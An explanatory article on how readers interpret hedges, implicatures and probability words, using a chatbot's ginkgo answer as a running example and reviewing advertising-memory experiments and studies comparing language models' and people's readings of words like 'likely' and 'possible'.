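# How readers interpret hedges and implications in AI-generated answers

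## What are hedges and implications, and when is one misread?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can state a claim flatly, soften it with a word such as "may" or "probably", or set facts side by side and leave the reader to draw the conclusion. The softening word is a hedge. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists have different names for the conclusion left to the reader. Researchers in all three fields have studied how much certainty people hear in such language, what they infer from it, and what they later believe, remember and do. Much of their work concerns human speakers, though some have recently begun to study text from AI systems.

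Suppose a 68-year-old user asks a chatbot what might help with her memory, and it answers: "Some studies suggest ginkgo may help memory, and many people over 60 take it daily." (Ginkgo is a supplement extracted from the maidenhair tree.) The answer contains two outright statements: that such studies exist, and that many people over 60 take ginkgo daily. The claim she cares about, that ginkgo helps memory, is hedged twice, with "some studies suggest" and "may". She could also easily conclude that ginkgo works and that she should take it, though the answer contains neither statement.

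### The basic terms

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, contrasts hedges with strengtheners such as "I am sure that", which increase that commitment. A *plain statement*, such as "Ginkgo helps memory", has neither.

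To make an *assertion* is to say something and mean it. "Many people over 60 take it daily" is an assertion. The hedged half of the answer is one too, but it asserts only that suggestive studies exist, which is less than readers may think. Proof that ginkgo does nothing for anybody would not show it to be false.

A statement *entails* a conclusion when the conclusion must be true if the statement is. For example, "Many people over 60 take ginkgo" entails that somebody takes ginkgo, so anyone who accepts the first claim and denies the second contradicts themselves.

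An *implicature* is something a speaker conveys without saying it, which the listener infers by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. In a stock example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies that she has to work. Alan learns that she isn't going, though she never said so. The usual test for an implicature is whether the speaker can take it back without contradiction. "Some athletes smoke" normally conveys that not all of them do, but a speaker can consistently add "indeed, all do." Similarly, "many people over 60 take it, though it does nothing for them" is slightly odd but consistent, so the second half of the answer contains no assertion that ginkgo works.

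The memory experiments use a looser term, *pragmatic implication*, for any conclusion that a sentence suggests but does not entail. It covers more than what a speaker implicates, because a reader can draw the conclusion even if the speaker did not mean to convey it. For example, "She dropped the glass on the stone floor" pragmatically implies that the glass broke, because readers know about glass and stone. Older experiments on advertising and courtroom testimony found that people often remembered such conclusions as if somebody had stated them.

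A *presupposition* is something a sentence takes for granted. If the chatbot had written "The benefits of ginkgo appear after six weeks", it would have presupposed that there are benefits, and so would the negative, "The benefits of ginkgo do not appear quickly". Presuppositions typically survive negation in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature* point out that the technical definitions of the term are not equivalent, so two authors may mean slightly different things by it.

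One short text can mix several of these. *The Proposition-Probability Model of Argument Structure and Message Acceptance*, a 2002 consumer research article by Areni, analyzes a magazine advertisement for a telephone company called Dingo Blue, which promised greater savings because it was an online company with lower overheads. Areni counts three stated propositions (the company is online, its overheads are lower, it offers greater savings) and two that the ad only implies, that being online is a reason to expect savings and that low overheads are too. The implied propositions are rules that connect the evidence to the claim. The ginkgo answer depends on a similar unstated rule, that people would not keep taking something every day if it did not work. This rule looks weak once stated, but readers may never examine it if it is left unsaid.

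### From the words to the implicature

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how listeners do this in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He proposed that people in conversation expect one another to follow a *cooperative principle*, by which each contribution should suit the purpose of the exchange at that point. He set out the principle as maxims under four headings. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and, more doubtfully, no more. Under Quality, they should avoid saying what they believe is false or lack adequate evidence for. Under Relation, they should be relevant, and under Manner, they should be clear, brief and orderly.

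The maxims matter here less as advice to speakers than as assumptions that listeners use. In one of Grice's examples a man standing by his car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage shut. So the motorist concludes that it is open, or at least may be, and has petrol to sell. The reasoning for the ginkgo answer runs the same way:

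1. The answer includes the remark that many people over 60 take ginkgo daily.
2. The user asked what helps memory, and the popularity of a supplement does not, taken by itself, answer that.
3. She has no reason to think that the chatbot has changed the subject or declined to help.
4. The remark does bear on her question if those people take ginkgo because it helps them.
5. Nothing in the answer heads off that thought, as "though popularity proves little" would have done.
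6. So she takes the remark to convey that ginkgo helps, and perhaps that someone of her age should take it too.

Listeners don't need to go through these steps consciously. Grice required only that an argument of this form could replace their intuitive grasp of the implication. But he also required the speaker to think that the listener can work out the implication. In *Conversations with Chatbots*, Connolly doubts that a system without beliefs or intentions can meet that condition, but a reader may go through the steps whether or not the system meets it.

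Readers also draw inferences from hedges. Grice imagines someone who asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France", which is less than the questioner needs. If the speaker is cooperating, he probably does not know the town and would have had to go beyond his evidence to name one. A reader can treat "may help" in the same way and conclude that the evidence supports nothing stronger. A reader who assumes cooperation therefore draws a cautious inference from the first half of the ginkgo answer and an encouraging one from the second, and Grice's theory has no rule for how readers combine the two.

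Critics also object that principles as general as Grice's maxims predict implicatures that nobody draws, and often fail to single out one. In Grice's own opening example, a man asked how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank replies that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. He might be hinting that the friend is easily tempted, or that the colleagues are crooks. The remark about people over 60 could likewise convey that ginkgo works, that it is safe, that taking it is normal at that age, or that the user should buy some. Reasoning from the maxims narrows the possibilities, but somebody has to ask readers to find out which of them they actually take away.

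An implicature is not part of what the words assert, so an answer can convey something false even when every statement in it is true. Philosophers commonly call this "misleading" when the speaker does it on purpose, and reserve "lying" for falsehoods she states outright. If Barb does have to work but is going to the party anyway, she has misled Alan without lying to him.

### Three standards for a misreading

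A reading can be judged wrong by at least three standards. A reader misreads a claim by the *wording standard* if she takes it as stronger than its words allow, and by the *evidence standard* if she takes it as stronger than the research on the question allows. She misreads it by the *accuracy standard* if she gives it more credit than the system's record on claims worded that way justifies.

Suppose the user finishes the ginkgo answer thinking there is about an even chance that ginkgo would help her ordinary forgetfulness. By the wording standard she has made no mistake, because "may" is compatible with an even chance. Hedges like "may" also have no precise value. Ulmer and colleagues report studies in which people used and understood "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

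By the evidence standard, the user has misread the hedge. Weiland, Ludeman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the trials in *Ginkgo biloba for cognitive impairment and dementia (Review)* for Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews of medical research. According to Georgetown University's *Study Finds No Evidence of Benefit for Ginkgo Biloba in Cognitive Impairment* (2026), the review covers dozens of studies and finds little to no benefit for people with memory complaints or mild cognitive impairment, though possibly a modest short-term improvement in dementia. "Some studies suggest" can still be true. An earlier review, summarised in Cochrane's *There is no convincing evidence that Ginkgo biloba is efficacious for dementia*, describes four then-recent trials. Three found no difference from placebo, and one found a very large effect. A single trial like that is enough to make a hedged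 sentence honest, but the user can learn very little from it about her own chances.

The accuracy standard requires another kind of information, which is how often the claims this chatbot hedges are true. Suppose someone checked a hundred health claims that it had hedged with "may", and the claim behind the hedge was true in 70 of them. Someone who knew this record but nothing about ginkgo would have grounds for more confidence than the user has. If only 20 had been true, her estimate of an even chance would be far too high. The match between expressed certainty and how often claims are true is called *calibration*. Of the claims to which a calibrated system gives a 45% chance, about 45 in 100 should be true.

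A chatbot may not have a single track record to compare with, either. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models while varying the role each model played, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Calibration changed drastically with the role. Across their tests, some models used strengtheners for correct answers and hedges for wrong ones, while others did the reverse. The models tested, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, have long been superseded, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. A user still sees only one "may" and has no log to check it against.

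A reader can also go beyond an answer's words and end up closer to the evidence. A man whose wife has dementia reads the same answer and concludes that ginkgo probably does a little for people in her condition. The answer contains a "may" and no mention of dementia, so he has read more into it than the words support. Yet his conclusion is closer to the 2026 review than that of the woman who read the words correctly. A report that people "overread" an AI's hedge therefore means little unless we know whether the researchers compared readers' conclusions with the answer's wording or with the evidence.

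Advertising regulators hold advertisers responsible for what their ads imply, although the word "misreading" suggests that the reader is at fault. *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, discusses an example similar to the ginkgo answer, an advertisement claiming that 90% of cardiologists regularly take a certain vitamin. It says that the ad likely conveys that the vitamin benefits the heart, and that the advertiser is as responsible for that implication as for the percentage. The standard is what reasonable consumers understand, whatever the advertiser intended. The guidance also treats "may" and "helps" as inadequate qualifiers, and says consumers will probably take "promising" or "preliminary" as a point in the product's favour. This is a regulator's judgment about advertisements, and people may not read a chatbot's answer to their question as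 they would a sales pitch.

### Interpretation, belief, memory and action

Studies of hedges and implications measure four outcomes. *Interpretation* is what the reader takes the answer to convey. To measure it, researchers can ask a question such as "According to this answer, how likely is it that ginkgo helps?" *Belief* is what the reader herself thinks after reading the answer, so they can ask just "How likely is it that ginkgo helps?" *Memory* is what she later recalls or recognises as having been in the answer. *Action* is what she does, such as buying the supplement or adopting the chatbot's answer as her own.

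Interpretation and belief come apart because understanding a claim does not commit anyone to it. A reader may be quite sure that the chatbot's answer amounts to a recommendation and not believe a word of it. Areni's model gives a way to see how two people with the same interpretation end up with different beliefs. It treats belief in a claim as a probability with two sources, the evidence offered and everything else:

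p(claim) = p(claim | data) × p(data) + p(claim | not data) × p(not data)

Suppose the claim is that ginkgo works, the data are that many people over 60 take it, and two readers are both 95% sure of the data. One thinks ginkgo has a 50% chance of working if many people take it and a 20% chance if they do not, so her belief in the claim is 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05, or about 49%. The other thinks popularity has no bearing on whether ginkgo works and puts the chance at 20% either way. Both have understood the sentence in the same way. Areni does not assume that people do this arithmetic, and he expects their beliefs to depart from it. He also proposed, as a hypothesis for others to test, that hedges increase acceptance when an argument rests on a rule that usually, but not always, holds. If so, a reader could understand a hedge correctly and believe the claim more because of it.

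A reader can understand a hedge correctly and later forget it. A user might read on Monday that ginkgo "may improve memory", believe it only tentatively, and tell a friend on Friday that the chatbot said ginkgo improves memory. Another user might recall the sentence word for word but have believed from the start that ginkgo works, because her sister is convinced it does. A test of what was in the text would catch the first user's error, but the second user would pass it.

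Action is even further removed from interpretation, because it depends on what is at stake. Researchers use *reliance* to mean acting on an AI's answer or adopting it, as distinct from saying that one trusts the AI. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong answer, and *underreliance* is rejecting a right one. Ulmer and colleagues note that people act differently on the same hedged response because their tolerance for risk differs. Price matters too. If a bottle of ginkgo costs $15 and the user would pay $100 for a better memory, a 20% chance of success is worth $20 to her, so she can sensibly buy it while believing that it will probably fail. Another reader may think it will probably work but decide against it because she already takes six pills a day.

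## What did the advertising and courtroom experiments find?

Many people who hear that a prisoner "was able to escape from jail" later remember hearing that he escaped, though he may not have done so or even noticed his chance. Harris uses this example in *Cognitive Psychology and Applied Linguistics* to introduce research that his laboratory at Kansas State University began in the 1970s. He and his colleagues wanted to know whether people make the same mistake with language they have reason to weigh carefully, such as courtroom testimony or an advertisement for something they might buy.

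### One claim in two wordings

Harris's 1977 experiment on commercials illustrates the basic design. Basic Research, a company that sold slimming products, included a copy of the paper in its legal filing *Respondents' Motion to Exclude Complaint Counsel Witness Michael B. Mazis* (2005) because the government's expert witness had relied on the paper.

Harris wrote 20 short commercials for invented products, averaging 49 words, each in two versions that differed in one critical claim. In a commercial for cold pills, the asserted version read "Taking Eradicold Pills as directed will get you through a whole winter without colds." The implied version read "Get through a whole winter without colds. Take Eradicold Pills as directed." Strictly speaking, the implied version is two pieces of advice, with no claim that the pills have any effect on colds.

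Harris made two sets of commercials, each with ten asserted and ten implied versions. Any commercial that was asserted in one set was implied in the other. Every student therefore heard both kinds of claim, and Harris could compare students who heard the asserted version of a commercial with students who heard the implied version.

The 180 students judged two statements about each commercial as true, false or of indeterminate truth value. One restated the critical claim, which for Eradicold was that someone who takes it as directed will have no colds this winter. The other was a filler, either plainly false or about something the commercial had not covered, such as laboratory tests against rival brands. The fillers kept "true" from being the obvious answer every time.

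The statement about having no colds follows from the asserted version, so students who heard that version should answer "true". Students who heard the implied version should answer "indeterminate" if they go strictly by the words. Harris wanted to know how often they answer "true" anyway, and whether they do so as often as students who heard the asserted version.

He also told the students to accept what they heard as true, because many people are naturally sceptical of advertising. A student who answered "true" was therefore reporting what she had learned from the commercial, even if she doubted that cold pills work. The design deliberately measures interpretation and memory rather than belief.

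### Testimony, commercials and slogans

Harris's group had tried the design two years earlier on mock courtroom testimony. Some students heard a witness say "I rang the burglar alarm", and others heard "I ran up to the burglar alarm." The second wording implies that the witness rang the alarm but doesn't say so, a difference that could matter to a jury. Half the students rated statements about the testimony immediately, and the other half did so two days later. They generally remembered both stated and implied claims as definite fact, even when the experimenters had warned them not to treat implications as facts.

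Other experiments relevant to the courtroom tested people's memory of an event instead of a sentence. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, then at the University of Washington, showed people a short film of an event such as a car accident and varied the wording of her questions about it. As Harris recounts, more people reported a broken headlight if she asked whether they had seen "the broken headlight" than if she asked about "a broken headlight". The film showed none, but "the" presupposes that there was one. In 1974 Loftus and Palmer asked how fast a car was going when it "smashed into" or "hit" another car. People who got "smashed" gave higher speeds, and a week later they were more likely to remember broken glass, which the film did not show either. These people were wrong about the accident itself, whereas the students in the burglar alarm experiment were wrong only about what a witness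 had told them. But Loftus's questions contained presuppositions and loaded verbs, so her results have less bearing on hedges.

In the 1977 experiment, Harris varied how much the students had to remember. Sixty had a transcript while they answered, sixty answered after each commercial, and sixty heard all twenty commercials first, so five to ten minutes passed before the test. Half of each group also received a warning about implied claims. Under the conditions closest to everyday listening, students were very poor at telling asserted claims from implied ones. They did much better with a warning, and better when they had less time to forget. When they did not answer "true" to a critical statement, they nearly always answered "indeterminate" rather than "false".

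Psychologists of language already knew of the effect from studies with simpler materials. Harris and Monaco reviewed that work in *The Psychology of Pragmatic Implication* (1978), and Harris summarised the review in the paper that Basic Research reprinted. He wrote that people remember implied and asserted information in much the same way, and typically do not notice that nobody stated the implied part. The studies used several kinds of memory test. Harris later got similar results outside the laboratory, with real commercials in television programmes that people watched at home.

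Psychologists outside his group found the same thing. In *The effectiveness of different types of pragmatic implications found in commercials*, Searleman and Carter (1988) had 40 college students judge claims from 16 taped commercials for fictitious products. Half the claims were asserted and half were implied. The students often responded to the implied claims as if the commercials had stated them outright. They did so more after a short delay than after a longer one, which we wouldn't expect if they were simply forgetting the exact words.

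All of these experiments concerned whether a statement was true. In *Memory for Implied Versus Directly Stated Advertising Claims*, Harris, Trusty and colleagues (1989) put advertising slogans into a story, some in a strong version ("Alka-Seltzer stops common aches") and some in a weak one ("Alka-Seltzer helps lessen common aches"), and gave readers a multiple-choice test. Readers frequently picked a strong wording after reading a weak one, and seldom did the reverse. They correctly recognised more of the strong slogans, but were more confident when they correctly recognised a weak one.

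"Seldom" may give too lopsided a picture, judging by three very similar experiments reported two years earlier in *An Experimental Test of the Relationship of Advertising Language to the Strength* (Harris, McCoy and colleagues, 1987). In the largest, 103 students read a story in which they drove through traffic past billboards and park benches with the radio on, and came across 16 slogans, eight strong and eight weak. For each slogan, a multiple-choice test offered strong and weak versions of both the actual claim and a different claim.

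Students picked a strong wording after weak slogans 3.58 times out of eight (45%), and a weak wording after strong slogans 2.67 times out of eight (33%). Choosing at random would have produced each mistake half the time, so the students remembered something about how strong the slogans had been, but their errors leaned towards the strong wording. The lean was modest. They chose a strong wording for about 56% of all 16 slogans, when the correct figure was 50%. A further 35 students who took only this test gave almost the same results.

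A fill-in-the-blanks test, in which the students supplied the missing words of each slogan, gave similar results. After weak slogans they wrote a strong wording 1.86 times out of eight on average and a weak one 2.06 times, so they were about as likely to strengthen a claim as to get its strength right. After strong slogans they wrote 2.17 strong wordings and 1.38 weak ones. They left about half the blanks empty or gave answers that fitted neither version, which is a reason for caution about drawing large conclusions from the rest. Some students filled in lines from real advertising for the same brands.

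### Ways to imply a claim

The wordings in these experiments suggest more than they state in different ways, and Harris gives examples of several. One way is to use what he calls hedge words. "Our toothpaste fights cavities" is true even if users still get cavities, and "This beer could be the best you've ever tasted" is true of almost any beer you haven't tried. Another is to make a comparison without saying what is being compared. The claim that a detergent "will make your clothes cleaner" is true, as Harris points out, if it cleans better than coal dust. Listeners assume a more sensible comparison, such as with other brands.

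Two adjacent sentences can suggest that one event caused the other, as in the Eradicold commercial. Most parents answer yes to a negative question such as "Isn't fine quality leather important for your family's shoes?" and may then assume that the advertised shoes are made of it. Incomplete statistics omit details readers need to judge them. In Harris's example, 75% of the doctors recommend a brand, which could mean three out of four doctors, all of them related to the manufacturer.

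The 1977 paper has a more elaborate case, an imaginary car called the Crampo Leprechaun. It has more front headroom than one rival, more room in the back than a second and a larger trunk than a third. A listener could easily conclude that it is the roomiest of the four, even though each rival may beat it on every other measure. Another commercial depends on a logical error. In its implied version, women who really care about looking their best use a certain hair dye. The test statement, that a woman who uses the dye must care about her looks, is the converse and does not follow. This is a different kind of mistake from thinking that Eradicold prevents colds, but the experiment counted both in the same total.

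Searleman and Carter compared four kinds of implication and found that some misled students more than others, but the ranking seems to depend on what researchers ask. In a 1993 experiment, also among the exhibits in the Basic Research filing, Harris and three colleagues compared a direct claim with five kinds of implied claim: hedge words, comparisons with no object, adjacent imperatives, incomplete statistics and negative questions. Each participant read 12 advertisements and rated, on seven-point scales, how true the claim was and whether they would want to try the product. Participants rated direct claims no truer and no more persuasive than many of the implied ones. The kinds of implication rated most true were not the ones that made people most want to try the product, and the two ratings were only weakly related.

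Some of the test statements in that experiment followed directly from the implied versions of the advertisements. For a detergent called Clean-All, participants rated the statement that it gets rid of stains. One of the implied versions was that Clean-All removes tough stains better. This doesn't specify what it is better than, but it does assert that the detergent removes stains, so anyone who rated the statement as true had read the advertisement correctly. Items like this would make implied claims look as convincing as direct ones even if readers were paying close attention to the wording.

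Many of the implied versions are a strong claim with a weakening word added, so the experiments are evidence about hedges as well as unstated conclusions. But Harris's term "hedge word" covers two things. "Could be the best" is a hedge in the usual sense. "Helps lessen common aches" commits the speaker fully to a smaller claim, that the tablets contribute to reducing aches. If the tablets do nothing, "helps lessen" is false, but "may stop" could still be defended. The slogans Harris and colleagues quote ("fights the flu" for "cures the flu", "helps lessen" for "provides instant relief for") are nearly all of the second kind. They are good evidence that readers lose track of "helps", but more indirect evidence that readers lose track of "may". The phrase "may help memory" in the ginkgo answer contains both kinds of hedge word.

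Mazis, the marketing professor in the Basic Research case, cited the experiments to support his opinion that the company's advertisements strongly implied rapid and visible fat loss. He had read the advertisements himself and tested no consumers. The company's lawyers objected that this was one man's opinion. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection has some merit. In the experiments, the psychologists chose the implication when they wrote the commercial and then asked only about that one. Their results show that people often accept such an implication when someone presents it to them, but not which implications readers will draw from an untested advertisement.

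### Misremembering, inferring or guessing

A student who hears the implied version of the Eradicold commercial may mark the statement about having no colds as true for any of three reasons. He may misremember the wording and think he heard a promise. He may remember the two sentences well but have concluded, reasonably, that the advertiser meant the pills were the reason for the winter without colds. Or he may remember nothing and guess that a commercial for cold pills probably promised something of the kind.

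It is a little harsh to call a participant's answer an error if he inferred the claim from the commercial. The claim goes beyond the commercial's wording, but Grice's maxim of Relation gives him good reason to connect the two sentences, and the advertiser surely wanted him to. When asked whether the statement is true "based on the commercial", he might well take the question to be about the message rather than the wording.

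In the 1993 experiment, the questions stood directly below each advertisement, so participants could look back whenever they liked. They still rated many implied claims about as true as direct ones. Faulty memory cannot explain that, so inference is the likely reason, except for lenient items like the one about Clean-All. Memory does seem to play a part in other conditions, because Harris's students in 1977 distinguished the two kinds of claim better the sooner they answered. Searleman and Carter's experiment found the opposite for short delays, perhaps because their students had forgotten too much by the later test to feel able to call anything true. Whatever the reason for that result, the effect of delay is poor evidence for any one explanation.

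Timing also matters because the test question may itself prompt the inference. Someone who skims a claim that a detergent gets clothes "cleaner" may not wonder what it is cleaner than until an experimenter asks whether it beats other brands. Johar, in *Consumer Involvement and Deception*, found that people who pay close attention tend to complete such comparisons while they read. Less attentive people may complete them only when asked, which can make it look as though the advertisement deceived them.

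Asking readers to rate a claim twice can show whether they inferred it while reading or whether their memory of it changed later. In *Effects of discourse force, sentence importance, and claim type on comprehension and recognition*, a study from Kansas State University, readers rated the truth of asserted and implied claims while they were reading and again in a later recognition test. A high first rating for an implied claim means the reader inferred it while reading, while a rise between the two ratings means the claim changed in memory. The claims appeared in business memos, personal letters and newspaper advertisements, and both the form of the message and the type of claim affected the ratings. Readers already distrusted advertising while they were reading, so the conclusions people draw from a sentence depend on where they find it.

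In *The Impact of Direct and Implied Claims in Advertising*, Gupta (2025) had people judge the truth of direct and implied claims on a computer. They judged direct claims more accurately and took longer over implied ones. If 96 people judged both kinds, as the statistics suggest, the standardised difference was about 0.2 for accuracy, which is small, and about 0.7 for speed. The slower responses are hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of the older experiments, that people store an implied claim as a stated fact and cannot tell the difference afterwards, because they should then respond to both kinds equally fast. The extra time could mean that people work out the implication when they get the question, though implied claims may also just take longer to read. The experiment is weak evidence because Gupta published it only as a one-page conference abstract without average scores.

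Tests of wording, like those with the slogans, avoid the problem of reasonable inference, because a reader who has to say whether she saw "stops" or "helps lessen" cannot defend the wrong answer as a fair reading of the message. But she can still guess, and her guesses may lean towards "stops" because advertisements are usually worded that way. To find out how much of the effect is guessing, an experiment needs a control group that sees neither version of the claim.

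In *Clinically studied or clinically proven?* (2023), Murphy, Schwartz and colleagues reported an experiment with such a group. They made three versions of a real magazine advertisement for a supplement said to support brain health. One described the ingredients as "clinically proven", one as "clinically studied", and one used neither phrase. A product that failed every trial could still be called "clinically studied". The participants were 150 young adults (average age 25) and 166 older adults (average age 72). Each looked at one version for a minute, spent another minute rearranging digits, and then answered questions about the advertisement. The critical question had five options: "clinically studied", "clinically proven", "scientifically studied", "scientifically proven" and "none of these". The table groups the answers only by whether they said "studied" or "proven", or neither.

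| Version of the advertisement | Chose "proven" | Chose "studied" | Chose "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clinically proven" | 56% | 34% | 10% |
| "Clinically studied" | 49% | 39% | 12% |
| Neither phrase | 50% | 36% | 14% |

About half the people who read "studied" picked "proven" (middle row), but people who had seen neither phrase picked it just as often (bottom row). Reading "studied" therefore cannot explain their choice, and the result does not show that people remember an implied claim as an asserted one. Those who had read "proven" chose it only slightly more often, and the difference between the groups was well within chance. When only the exact phrase counted as correct, just 26% of all participants got the question right, compared with the 20% expected from blind guessing among the five options. Those who were right were no more confident than those who were wrong, and older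 people did about as well as younger ones.

Murphy and colleagues suggest that people who had no clear memory of the phrase relied on their general idea of what such advertisements say. Most participants remembered that the advertisement showed a doctor, and 72% knew the age groups it was aimed at, so they had looked at the page, but they may never have taken in the phrase. Every participant also saw the answer options in the same order, which could have pushed some of them towards a particular choice. The experiment provides no evidence that "clinically studied" turned into "clinically proven" in anyone's memory. The mistake could still do harm, because somebody who wrongly thinks a supplement has been "proven" to work may buy it whether the belief came from memory or from a guess.

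The same objection applies only partly to the older experiments. In the slogan experiments, students' answers differed depending on which version they had read, so they were not relying on expectation alone. But neither those experiments nor the 1977 one included a version without the critical claim. If Harris had made a third set of commercials, in which the Eradicold ad didn't mention a winter without colds, some students would probably still have marked the statement as true, because people expect a cold pill to stop colds.

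## How much certainty do readers hear in an AI's hedge?

Researchers usually measure the strength of a hedge by asking people to turn it into a number. For example, they might ask, "If a report calls an event 'likely', what is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that it will happen?" People can see the phrase while they answer, so their answers reflect how they interpret it rather than how well they remember it.

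### Putting numbers on phrases

Much of the early work came from intelligence agencies, whose readers have to act on words such as "probable". In 1964 Sherman Kent of the CIA proposed a scale on which "probable" meant about 75% and "almost certain" about 93%. Later, 23 NATO officers gave their own numbers for such phrases and did not keep to Kent's scale, although they knew it. Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider describes this history in the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, along with his own 2019 survey. He asked his contacts on social media about 17 probability phrases, and 123 people replied, most of them undergraduates. The table gives eight of the phrases.

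| Phrase | Median answer | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–98% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 80–95% |
| We believe | 75% | 65–85% |
| Likely | 70% | 65–75% |
| Probably | 70% | 60–75% |
| About even | 50% | 50% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 10–30% |
| Improbable | 10% | 5–22.5% |

The spread in the last column matters as much as the median. About a quarter of the respondents put "unlikely" at 10% or less and about a quarter at 30% or more, so two patients who read that a side effect is unlikely may imagine risks that differ threefold. Readings of "we believe", the closest of the 17 to a chatbot's "I think", vary just as widely. The average reading can also match what the writer meant even though every reader misunderstood. If half the readers take a phrase to mean 65% and the other half 95%, the average is 80%, but a writer who meant 80% has misled all of them by 15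 points.

Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies of probability phrases. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, recount that people's readings of "possible" fell into two groups, one near zero and one near 50%. The average was about 37%, which few of them can have had in mind. Perhaps one group took "possible" to mean that nobody can rule the thing out, and the other that it might well happen. The "may" in "ginkgo may help memory" seems open to the same two readings.

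A much larger quiz, taken by more than 5,000 people, found similar disagreement. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that they disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which officially means a 40–50% chance in British government use. Asked whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable, they split almost evenly. Some people ranked two phrases one way and then gave them numbers in the opposite order, and one in five rounded every answer. The data are too rough for a difference of two or three percentage points between phrases to mean much.

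### The 80% and 65% figures

In February 2026, Mayank Kejriwal of the University of Southern California wrote in *Fortune* that a model "might" use "likely" for an 80% probability while a reader assumes something closer to 65% (Kejriwal, 2026, *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*). He offered these figures as an example, but the headline omitted the "might" and claimed that chatbots mean 80% when they say "likely" while humans hear 65%.

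The research behind it is Tang, Shen and Kejriwal's 2024 preprint, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, which the journal *npj Complexity* later published. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two small Llama models from Meta, and ERNIE-4.0 from the Chinese company Baidu, all of which are now old. They compared the models with the answers of Fagen-Ulmschneider's 123 contacts instead of running their own survey, so they tested the same 17 phrases, which are the eight in the table and nine others, such as "very good chance", "better than even" and "chances are slight". The 17 phrases don't include "may", "might", "possible" or "maybe", although Kejriwal's article says that models and people diverge sharply on "maybe".

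GPT-4's numbers differed significantly from people's for 12 of the 17 phrases, and GPT-3.5's for 11. Ballon's *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, the university's account of the published version, gives 13 of 17. GPT-4's median was the same as the human median for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". The medians were 10 points apart for "probable", "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance", and 15 for "likely".

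That 15-point gap matches the headline's, but both of the headline's percentages are about five points too low. The survey's median for "likely" was 70%, and the headline's 65% is the bottom of the middle half of responses. Ballon describes GPT-4's figure as higher than people's, so a 15-point gap puts it at about 85%.

A more serious difficulty is that the people and the models answered different questions. Fagen-Ulmschneider's contacts gave a number for a phrase. Tang and colleagues put the phrase into short sentences, 15 of them in the main comparison, and asked the model to estimate the probability of the event. One sentence said that a museum "likely" gets crowded on weekends. Most people know that museums are busier on weekends, so they too might answer above 70% if asked about the museum rather than the word. The prompt mixes the meaning of the phrase with the model's background knowledge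 of the event, which could account for some of the 15 points.

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Belém and colleagues tested whether readers' own beliefs about a statement affect how much confidence they hear in a hedge. Suppose Anna thinks it "likely" that Lima is the capital of Peru, and Ben thinks it "likely" that Lima is the capital of Chile. Both express the same confidence, so a reader estimating that confidence should give both the same number. According to a summary by Petridis and colleagues, the language models tested gave roughly human-like numbers overall, but gave the same phrase a higher number when they took the statement to be true. People did this too, but much less.

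Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 phrases conveyed without any context. They compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people. The models put the phrases in the same order as people do and matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other phrases, the models generally gave higher numbers than people. The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at 37%.

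The gap for "likely" was much smaller than GPT-4's 15 points. Petridis and colleagues report that people's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96, so the models' numbers for those two words were about five points higher than people's on average. The excess was somewhat larger for negative words like "unlikely", though that difference was barely significant. The comparison with GPT-4 is loose because the two studies used different models and different human data. Petridis and colleagues also used only one wording of each question, and their human averages come from decades-old studies.

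### What it means for a model to "mean" 80%

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a next word, and nothing in that process requires it to attach a percentage to "likely". Before asking whether a model means 80%, researchers have to decide what would count as meaning it. There are at least four candidates:

- the number the model gives when someone asks what "likely" stands for
- the probability it describes as "likely" when it has the figure in front of it
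- how sure the model is of the claims it calls "likely"
- how often those claims turn out to be true

For an ideal weather forecaster, four numbers would agree. She would say that "likely" means 80%, use the word when her charts show 80%, feel 80% sure, and be right on 80 out of 100 such days. The headline finding rests entirely on the first number, the one a model gives when asked what "likely" means. That number is the easiest of the four to collect, but it matters least to someone deciding whether to believe an answer.

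Petridis and colleagues tested whether models interpret a phrase the same way they use it. They gave each model random numbers from 0 to 100, asked for a phrase to describe each one, and then asked separately what number the phrase stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by an average of 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's by 15. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25, and four small models did worse than that. The stronger models do seem to have fairly stable meanings of their own for these phrases.

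Models may still choose words badly when they have to work out the probability first. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 lists of 20 measurements and asked it to complete a sentence about the next one. In one list, 12 of 20 heights were below 99, so the next height had about a 60% chance of being below 99 too. GPT-4 did better than chance on such problems but made many mistakes. However, the marking was strict. The correct answer for the heights was "maybe", because "likely" started just above 61%, but few readers would feel misled by "likely" for a 60% chance.

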